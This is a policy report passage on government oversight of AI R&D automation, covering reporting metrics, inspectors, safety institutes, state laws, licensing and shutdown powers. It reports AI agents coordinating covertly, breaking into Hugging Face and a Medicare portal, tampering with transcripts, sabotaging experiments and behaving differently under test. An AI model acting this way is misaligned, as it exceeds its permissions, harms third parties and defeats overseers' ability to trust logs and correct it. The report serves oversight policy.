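Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require developers to report how much of the research AI systems do and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, as signs that an intelligence explosion is starting. Developers would also have to report incidents involving internal systems and describe their oversight, including how they decide to widen internal use and who monitors the systems in important research decisions.

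Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, turn this into 14 metrics. They recommend four as promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments, which might publish only industry totals:

- how far AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions;
- how often, and how seriously, AI systems try to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging experiments;
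- how the company divides its compute between training, experiments, internal use and customers;
- what share of its research spending goes on compute.

The last of these is the easiest to collect because companies already keep the accounts. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year on compute for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so compute's share is 50%. If it adds $4 billion of compute, the share rises to 75%. The new compute might be running automated researchers or one enormous training run. Data on how the developer divides its compute helps to tell these apart, since automated researchers would increase internal use.

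Oversight is harder to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. A company could estimate part of this gap by instructing a model to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's monitors notice. It could also track how many pieces of AI-written work turn out to have defects. An inspector should worry if defects are rising while AI systems take part in more of the important decisions.

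Incidents are direct evidence of problems, but a low count may only mean that nobody is looking. Records can also be unreliable. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on security tests in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board. They accessed the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their transcripts. Inspectors who rely on a developer's logs need to know that the systems under inspection cannot edit those logs.

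Most of the metrics also lag, since they measure automation that has already happened. Progress may also be far from proportional to automation. Suppose AI systems did their part of the research instantly while people did theirs at the usual speed. If AI did 90% of the work, research could go at most ten times as fast. If it did 99%, the limit would be a hundred times as fast. The indicator would have risen by only nine percentage points while the limit on speed rose tenfold. Headcount could mislead in the other direction, because a company may hire more researchers as long as a few tasks done by people still limit the pace of research.

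A government would therefore do better to watch several indicators together than to wait for one to cross a threshold. It also needs honest figures from companies, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

### Four levels of access

Company reports are the lowest level. They cost the government little, but they contain only what the company knows and chooses to write down. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes incidents that the company did not know about at first. One of Anthropic's testing models submitted one visa application through the State Department's public website in May 2026 and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September, so even an honest report filed at the end of August would have left them out.

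At the next level, outsiders test the model themselves, so they no longer have to rely on the company's account of what it can do. But each test covers only one version of the model at one time, and models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds want mandatory federal safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models escape the closed environments meant to hold them.

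Audits examine the organisation as well as the model. An auditor can read internal records, interview staff and compare the rules with what people do. For example, a company may require its AI systems to get human approval for certain actions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them properly. Testing the model would not reveal this, but an auditor could check how long staff spent on a sample of approvals. If most took two seconds, staff were probably not reading the requests properly.

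Resident inspectors, the highest level, work at the developer full-time. They can learn of a decision before the company carries it out, and they don't have to guess which documents to ask for. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a short, voluntary version of this, and the company decided how much of the evidence readers could see. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider embedding their own evaluators or accredited private auditors in some companies. They think strict requirements are most justified for developers at the frontier of automated research, or for those whose research automation exceeds some threshold.

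Each step up costs more and exposes more of the company's secrets. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would pay a lot to learn what an inspector knows about how a developer uses its compute. This is a real objection to resident inspection, and the inspectors would need security at least as good as the developer's.

### What nuclear and bank inspectors can do

Chan and colleagues name two American precedents. One is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They can go almost anywhere on the site, watch repairs and tests, and read the operator's records. According to Kwon and Casper, they also have real-time access to monitoring data. The inspectors report what they find to the commission, which can fine the operator, demand repairs or order it to shut the reactor down. The inspectors themselves do not run the plant or give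 orders to its staff.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and has long kept teams of examiners at the largest ones. They can examine any of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They grade its management and risk controls, usually in confidence, and tell the board what to fix. If the bank does not comply, the agency can issue binding orders, impose fines and remove executives.

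Nuclear inspectors mostly check whether a plant complies with its licence and technical specifications. Bank examiners rely more on judgement, because a bank can follow every rule and still be badly run. Chan and colleagues, citing Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), make a similar distinction between embedding people to audit AI research and embedding them to supervise it.

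Banking is the closer match for AI. Nobody has a technical specification for a safe automated laboratory, and the field changes too quickly for one to last. But bank examiners have some agreed measures, such as how much capital a bank holds against its losses. AI inspectors have nothing comparable yet, so a developer could dispute almost any criticism as a matter of opinion.

Both systems have failed with inspectors in place. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had taken years, and the NRC's resident inspectors, who were there throughout, missed it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to a review by the Federal Reserve, which supervised it. The Federal Reserve had not made the bank fix the problems in time.

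Resident inspection is still the best of the four levels for an intelligence explosion, because it is the only one that can track a system that changes every day. But inspectors read at human speed, so they would need independent AI tools to keep up with the laboratory's records.

### The AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are the closest thing to an AI inspectorate today. Britain founded the first in 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. It tests leading models before and after release, studies how to keep AI systems under control, and helps companies improve their safeguards.

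The UK AI Security Institute calls itself a research organisation, and its description of its work mentions no power to demand access to a model or to block one. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, notes that developers give it early access voluntarily. The institute can therefore learn a great deal, but only as long as companies keep granting that access.

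The Biden administration set up the American AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside the government's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its core work of evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. Congress had not yet established it in law, so the executive was free to reshape it.

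In November 2026, an Associated Press investigation, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that CAISSI had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute was filling in. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

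The investigation also reported, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a similar account from the news site The Information, which cited a White House official. In that account, three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science director and the National Cyber Director. In both accounts, control was moving towards the president's staff.

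Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Both could happen. But outsiders have less information about CAISSI's work now that it has stopped publishing, and more influence would not help them judge that work.

### What happened when one government wanted to go first

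Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members share testing methods and have run joint tests, but the network does not give one member the right to examine another's companies.

Stan recounts that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from Britain. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

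The American reason was understandable. If a new model can find flaws in government computers, the government would want to repair them before anybody else has the model. But a few weeks of delay would matter much more during an intelligence explosion, when a model might be obsolete before a second institute could test it. Britain's institute is the better funded of the two, but its access still depended on foreign companies and on what the American government asked of them. British testing is useful even when the Americans have already tested a model, because two institutes with different methods are less likely to miss the same fault.

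### What the law makes developers report

Several laws now require developers to provide what the institutes can only request. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, as does a similar law in Illinois. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice sets out the duties of companies that sign it. Kwon and Casper compare all of these except the Illinois law, which came later.

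| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required even if the model is never released |
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary each quarter | Confidential summary each quarter | A high-level description of the company's safety process |
| How officials know whom to regulate | No register | Developers must register and renew every two years | No register of internal systems |
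| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle serious risks | None in the act | Outside Kwon and Casper's comparison |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. They also require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, so their rules cover more than laws that apply only to products on sale. New York has also put its AI office in the department that supervises banks, so it could readily use bank supervision as a model if it ever wants to go further.

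Kwon and Casper find weaknesses in all of these laws, starting with their scope. California and New York require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. European law is probably broader. It covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper argue that its exemption for scientific research should not cover systems that speed up commercial development, though no court has tested this reading.

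Timing is a second weakness. Developers decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to report. A company could retrain an internal system a little every day through January and February, judge each change too minor to report, and have a very different system by March. The quarterly summary would eventually include these changes, but if AI progress were ten times as fast as today, each quarter would contain two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace.

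Officials also have few ways to check the information they receive. California and New York get summaries without the test results behind them. In the European Union, a developer has to write a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. A company could argue that it never places a purely internal model on the market, although Kwon and Casper think that building the model into a working internal system may count as doing so.

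A federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would allow the Department of Energy to demand code, training data and model weights. This would give officials deep access, but they would first have to know which company to ask and what it had. The bill's main penalty, a ban on deployment, would apply only when a developer releases a system outside the company. A company could breach its duty to cooperate and run a powerful system internally for years, and outsiders might not know.

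Illinois has gone furthest on verification. Its act is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. Chan and colleagues think tentative extrapolations point to AI systems completing months-long research projects by the middle of that year, so the first audit could come after the change it would be most useful for detecting.

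*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's general approach. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. *Trust but Verify* argues that this is a good way for the state to learn, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could be dangerous. The law's provisions for verification are still limited, and the report says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

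The US government has begun to demand reports too. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House task force on AI told all AI companies that disclosing incidents immediately and repairing the harm was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the task force's statement named no penalty for companies that failed to comply. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed the same month that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models. This proposal would address an intelligence explosion more directly than the task force's demand, because it covers ordinary research as well as accidents.

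### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

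New York's 72-hour reporting deadline was not yet in force, and it might not have applied anyway. California and New York require reports of "critical safety incidents". California's definition covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developers to escape control in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A break-in that hurt nobody could easily fall outside it. That makes the definition too narrow for a government trying to detect a loss of control, because a harmless break-in by an AI agent is the kind of warning it would want.

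Even where a deadline applies, it starts only when the company discovers the incident or has good reason to believe one occurred. A company that monitors its agents badly therefore gets more time to report than one that monitors them well, unless the law also sets a standard for monitoring. Anthropic's late discovery of the visa applications suggests late discovery is an ordinary problem, even at a developer that investigates its own models.

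A report would also have gone to officials outside Australia. California's law directs reports to the state's emergency services office. Kwon and Casper's list of the bodies to which officials may pass them includes the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but no foreign governments. European rules direct reports to European officials. Australia needed the developer to have a duty to tell the victim directly, which is roughly what the White House demanded of Anthropic in October.

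Only some forms of greater access would have helped. Testing the model before release might have shown that it could break into a portal, but would not have revealed the actual break-in. An auditor who sampled the logs might have found the breach months later. A resident inspector could have known as soon as the company did, or sooner with good monitoring tools, but an American inspector would still have needed permission to tell the Australian government. Australia evidently did not detect the break-in on its own either. Governments can improve their detection by monitoring their own systems for AI agents, which doesn't require the consent of any developer or ally.

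### What an institute could do after the transition

Once superintelligent systems exist, an AI safety institute could still be a tester, an inspector, an adviser in a crisis or a certifier. These jobs need different powers, and an institute set up for one may be badly suited to another.

Testing is closest to what the institutes already do. To continue, they would need a legal right to examine systems before internal deployment, because the important decisions would already have been made by the time of public release. They would also need their own secure compute and AI systems good enough to help with the examination. Britain is much better placed than the United States to meet this second need. The harder problem is that a superintelligent system might recognise a test, so the testers would also have to study its inner workings.

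Inspectors watch the developer as well as the system, so they would be useful even if nobody could fully test the system. They could check who can change its goals, whether its logs are secure and whether the company uses it for undisclosed purposes. They would need a legal right to enter, see records and question staff, and employees who volunteer information would need legal protection. Inspection would also need many more people. Ten inspectors at each of five developers, at $250,000 each for salary and overheads, would cost $12.5 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget. A government could easily afford that, but it would have difficulty finding 50 suitable people whom the developers had not already hired. The institute would also have to rotate the inspectors so that they did not come to think like the company's staff.

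In a crisis, an adviser tells ministers what a system can probably do and which responses might work, while other parts of government command the response. The advisory role requires little new law beyond a right to information in an emergency, but it does require staff who are on call, hold security clearances and already know the systems, because they could not learn about them quickly enough during the crisis. CAISSI's move towards the White House might help here, since the president's staff are more likely to listen to an adviser they know and trust.

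A certifier declares that a system meets a standard, and others then rely on the certificate. A licensor might require one, and foreign governments might accept it in place of their own tests. Parliament or Congress would have to decide what the certificate means, who may challenge it and how long it lasts. A certificate for a system that keeps changing could not last long. Most importantly, the certifier must be able to refuse a certificate. The British institute works closely with developers and depends on them for access, so at present it would risk losing that access if it failed one of their models. A refusal by CAISI might displease a White House that wants American companies to lead the world.

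Independence therefore matters most for certification, though testers and inspectors need it too. A legislature could give an institute a director with a fixed term, a multi-year budget, and a duty to send its findings to the legislature even when it cannot publish them. It could also split the work, keeping crisis advisers close to the head of government and certifiers well away from that office. A small country with too few experts to staff both might do better to share a certifier with its allies.

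## Deciding what may be trained, used and released

A certificate from an AI safety institute has little force while developers are free to go ahead without one. Licensing supplies that force: it forbids an activity until an authority permits it, as American law does with new medicines and nuclear reactors. People use the word loosely, and several other arrangements get confused with it:

- In voluntary testing, a developer lets officials examine a model but may release it whatever they find.
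- Under compulsory notice, a developer must submit a model and wait, but doesn't need anyone's approval. Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act comes close to this. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market, or pay at least $100,000 a day.
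- With standards enforced afterwards, a developer acts without asking and pays a penalty if it breaks a rule. The FRONTIER Act works this way, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, as the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains. The government would license the auditors but not the models.
- Under prohibition, nobody can get permission at all.

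These arrangements differ most when officials do nothing. Under licensing, the developer has to wait for an answer, while under compulsory notice the model goes on sale on day 22. The choice of default matters a great deal because officials would often be too busy to answer during an intelligence explosion.

### Four points at which to require permission

A government could require developers to get a licence before they train a model, use it internally, release it to the public, or use it for further AI research.

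| Permission needed for | What officials could examine | How a developer might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Plans, compute and the developer's record | Improve an existing model instead |
| Internal deployment | The finished model and the access it will have | Call the use a trial |
| Public release | The model, its safeguards and its likely users | Keep the model inside the company |
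| AI research | The research tasks and the system's permissions | Call the work ordinary software engineering |

Deciding before a model is trained is safer but less well informed, because nobody can test the model yet. A decision at public release can draw on tests, but by then the model may already have spent months helping to build its successor.

A licence for AI research addresses the cause of an intelligence explosion most directly, but it is also the hardest to define, since no regulator could approve every bug fix that an AI system writes. A workable licence would probably cover specific powers, such as starting large training runs or changing another model's goals without human approval.

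### The American order of June 2026

The United States has come closest to licensing, although it officially rejects the idea. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

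The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and choose those partners together with officials. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

Officials finished the framework by early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments, so they could miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at AI research. The White House had still not published the framework in October. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

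### Export controls as a licence

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

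This control was far broader. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters (2026), which saw a copy. Officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

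Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company argued that the jailbreak had uncovered only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It said that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

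On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, in which Lutnick noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew all the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days.

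The letter's legal basis was shaky. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had already covered model weights, so *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) isn't quite right to call the letter the first use of export controls on them. According to Mayer Brown, it was also new for Lutnick to treat the model itself as controlled technology and remote access to it as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior export official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require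 them to.

This power has a large gap for a government facing an intelligence explosion. Export law depends on who receives a technology, so Anthropic's American staff could presumably have kept using both models for research throughout. AI agents presumably could have too, since they have no nationality.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the full argument that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. On the day Anthropic regained limited use of Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release on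 July 8.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also argues in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order effectively created a mandatory approval system.

By the strict definition, they are only half right. OpenAI was legally free to release GPT-5.6 in full. But a developer that had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight would have been reckless to refuse a request from the same government. OpenAI behaved like a licence applicant, but without the published criteria, decision deadline and right of appeal that a licensing statute normally provides. The evidence covers only two developers over one summer, so it doesn't show that the practice will last.

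NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order, despite its disclaimer, creates a government test that a compulsory system would need to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Congress could later attach legal consequences to that test, though it would need to add tests of skill at AI research.

### What Congress has proposed

Anthropic, the company the letter affected most, doesn't oppose licensing. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress likewise wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

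Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18. According to Mills, developers would have to give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release, to check whether they help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills describes a duty to submit models but no power to reject them, so the review as described would not be a licence. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a power to reject models, along with a legal duty of care for AI companies. Their draft would also override state AI laws, so the country could lose those rules and gain a federal power that officials might never use.

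Representative Ro Khanna has called for a new federal agency and for certification of new models, Semafor reports. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and WilmerHale expects the new majorities to look closely at how companies test models before release (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

A licensing law would also face a constitutional challenge. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before anyone hears it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that restricting the release of open models or remote access to models would be a prior restraint, and that classifying AI research would be a textbook example. They think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. Requiring a licence to run a powerful system in a data centre would therefore probably be easier to defend than requiring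 one to publish a paper.

### Licences designed for an explosion

Most of these bills assume that a developer finishes a model, submits it and waits. In an intelligence explosion, the model would keep changing, so the licensor would have to control an ongoing process. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider three kinds of rule.

A government could allow continued development only if the developer meets safety conditions, such as reliable monitoring of automated research. Inspectors could test the monitoring by planting sabotage, but if the required detection rate stayed fixed, more sabotage would go undetected as the amount of research grew. With a 99% requirement, a developer could pass while missing about one of 100 sabotage attempts a month, and still pass while missing about 100 of 10,000 once its automated workforce had grown. A limit on the expected number of undetected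 attempts would work better, because the developer would have to improve its monitoring as the workforce grew.

A limit on how much capabilities may grow in a given period would keep an intelligence explosion closer to a pace that institutions can follow. A licensor might allow training efficiency to double every four and a half months, as it does today. If research sped up tenfold, a developer would use up its allowance in two weeks and then have to wait four months.

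The difficulty with limiting the pace of AI progress is agreeing on what to measure. Estimates of Anthropic's recent speed-up run from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a limit of twice the old pace would have been met under some estimates and broken under others. An average score can also hide a sudden jump in one dangerous skill. And a developer could save up improvements while it waited and apply them all on the first day of the next period. To prevent that, the limit would also have to cover research results, which are much harder to count than finished models.

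Chan and colleagues also suggest requiring some automated research to run in isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection. This would make it harder for a system to escape or for anyone to steal its weights. Inspectors could measure how much data leaves. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the licence allows one gigabyte out per day, copying them out would take nearly three years.

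Even a small file can do harm. A few pages could contain the design of a weapon or a hidden flaw to be built into the next model, and the developer wants its researchers to carry results out because that is the purpose of the research. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Inspectors would have to regularly attack the barrier with AI systems at least as capable as the ones inside.

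### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has imposed similar limits on itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. These restrictions apply at three of the four points where a government could require a licence.

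The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, December 2026).

Starting a training run six weeks late can delay the model by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Suppose the run would have taken 90 days. At the present rate of improvement, six more weeks of research makes training about 24% more efficient, so the same run takes 73 days and the model arrives 25 days late instead of 42. Even that delay matters only if Anthropic would otherwise have been the first to reach the dangerous capability, since other developers have not stopped, and only if this model would have reached it.

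Delaying the start of training gains a licensor very little time by itself. The licensor would also have to slow the research that continues during the wait and apply the same rule to every leading developer. The delay could still be worthwhile for Anthropic if it uses the six weeks to fix security problems that would be harder to fix later, a benefit that the number of days postponed does not measure.

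The 14-day wait may prove the more important experiment, because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps to build the next. But the same wait would delay more progress as research sped up, and a company could hardly keep it up voluntarily while its competitors continued without one.

### Models that never go on sale

Licensing at release assumes that developers want to release their best models, and that may be changing. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and some of these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping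 a model internal does not make it safe.

Most of the American proposals would not require a company to submit anything if it never released its model. The executive order's framework gives the government access before a developer shares a model with trusted partners. The American AI Security Act applies before release, and the text published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) provides for testing before "public release".

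A strict release licence could make this worse. If officials barred a company from selling a model, the company could still use it for AI research and sell a weaker product improved by that research. It would earn money from the barred model while customers, outside researchers and most regulators knew nothing about it. The ban would protect the public from misuse by customers but would not address loss of control inside the laboratory.

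The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, but not to get permission first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on December 4, calls for independent safety testing before systems are "used or deployed", which could include internal use. To enforce testing before internal use, the law would have to define when use begins. One clear starting point would be when a model can first change the company's code or start experiments without a person approving each step. Inspectors could check this in the access logs, and the rule would apply even if the company called the work a trial.

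### Prohibition

A licensing system amounts to a ban if no developer can ever meet its conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should act now and not wait for another warning. The Future of Life Institute's proposal combines the two approaches by testing most of the powerful systems and banning the most dangerous.

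A ban has advantages over case-by-case licensing. Officials have no permits to sell or give to friends, and developers can't wear them down with repeated applications. A ban also appeals to people who think no available test could show that a superintelligence is safe.

A ban on superintelligence needs a boundary that officials can recognise in advance, because by the time a model is demonstrably superintelligent, someone has already broken the law. Legislators would have to ban something earlier and easier to measure, such as training runs above a certain size or AI research without human approval. Someone would then have to decide whether each ambitious project fell within the ban, so in practice enforcing it would require something very like a licensing office.

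### Objections to licensing

Critics worry about capture, in which an industry ends up controlling its regulator. A licensing office would have to hire people who understand frontier models, and many of them would come from the developers and hope to return. Large companies can also afford paperwork that would ruin a small competitor. An article in Just Security argues that the voluntary framework may give power to the industry and the White House together. OpenAI has publicly called for federal safety rules, which could be an attempt to gain such power or a sincere request for regulation. Legislators could exempt small developers, require published reasons for every decision, and bar licensing officials for several years from taking jobs at companies they have licensed. These measures would not eliminate the risk of capture, but banks and drug companies have the same incentives to influence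 their regulators, and few people think those regulators should be abolished.

Favouritism is a more immediate danger, because a licensor can help one company by being slow to approve the others. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every developer except a favoured one. The events of June made this less hypothetical. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. Common criteria and a quick appeal to a court would help, as would a rule that any restriction applies to every model with the same measured capability. Such a rule would have tested Anthropic's claim about rival models.

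Licensing also delays the benefits of AI, including medicines and better defences. When Anthropic switched off its models, allied countries lost cybersecurity tools along with everybody else, according to Axios. The harm from delay is easy to underestimate because nobody can name the patients who would have received a drug sooner. But a licensor can allow some users access before others. The letter of June 26 let organisations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 while the public waited, and a statute could provide for staged permission of this kind from the start.

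Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* argues that American limits on release and export could slow innovation and help Chinese companies win customers abroad. This is a strong commercial argument against long release delays but a weaker security argument, because the American government can still use a model it has kept off the market. Limits on training or automated research, however, would slow the development of the country's most advanced systems as well as its exports. A government that feared falling behind would probably suspend such limits just when they began to matter, unless its rivals had agreed to similar ones.

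Finally, any threshold written into law will become outdated. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's law uses the same figure. If training efficiency keeps doubling every four and a half months, then in 27 months a developer could get the same capability with one sixty-fourth of the computing, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The law would no longer cover the model, even though it would be just as dangerous. During an intelligence explosion, this could happen in weeks.

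The executive order avoids this by letting the NSA director set the threshold according to what models can do. But the tests are classified, so a developer may have to ask whether its model is covered. Congress could instead publish the threshold and have it expire every few months, with a much lower one taking effect if officials failed to renew it. Developers would then have a strong reason to help the government keep its tests up to date.

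## Ordering a shutdown: legal authority and physical ability

A licensor can refuse permission for a system before anyone switches it on. If something goes wrong with a system that is already running, the government needs both the legal power to stop it (shutdown authority) and the practical means to do so (shutdown capability).

The legal authority to order a shutdown can exist without the physical ability to carry it out, and vice versa. In June 2026, Anthropic pulled both of its newest models within hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The government's authority was doubtful, but the shutdown worked because Anthropic complied and could cut off every customer. If the company had refused, or if copies had been running elsewhere, even a lawful order might have achieved nothing.

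### Slowing, suspending, stopping and deleting

People use "shutdown" for several measures that differ in how much they disrupt and how easily officials can reverse them.

The mildest option is to slow a system down by giving it less compute or allowing fewer copies to run. If a system works fifty times as fast as its overseers, cutting it to a tenth of its speed still leaves it five times as fast, and its users still get their answers, but more slowly. Suspension stops the system but lets the developer keep the weights and restart it after fixing the problem. A permanent stop forbids restarting, but the weights may remain in storage, where somebody could steal them.

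Deleting a model's weights prevents anyone from running it again only if there are no other copies. Deletion also destroys evidence that investigators would need, and nobody can undo it if the order was a mistake. The developer would still know how to train a replacement. So suspension is usually the better first order, and deletion makes sense mainly when officials think they can't keep the stored weights secure.

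An order also has to specify which activities must stop. A company that stops offering a model to customers may still be using it for internal research, and may be training its successor in another building.

### Earlier laws

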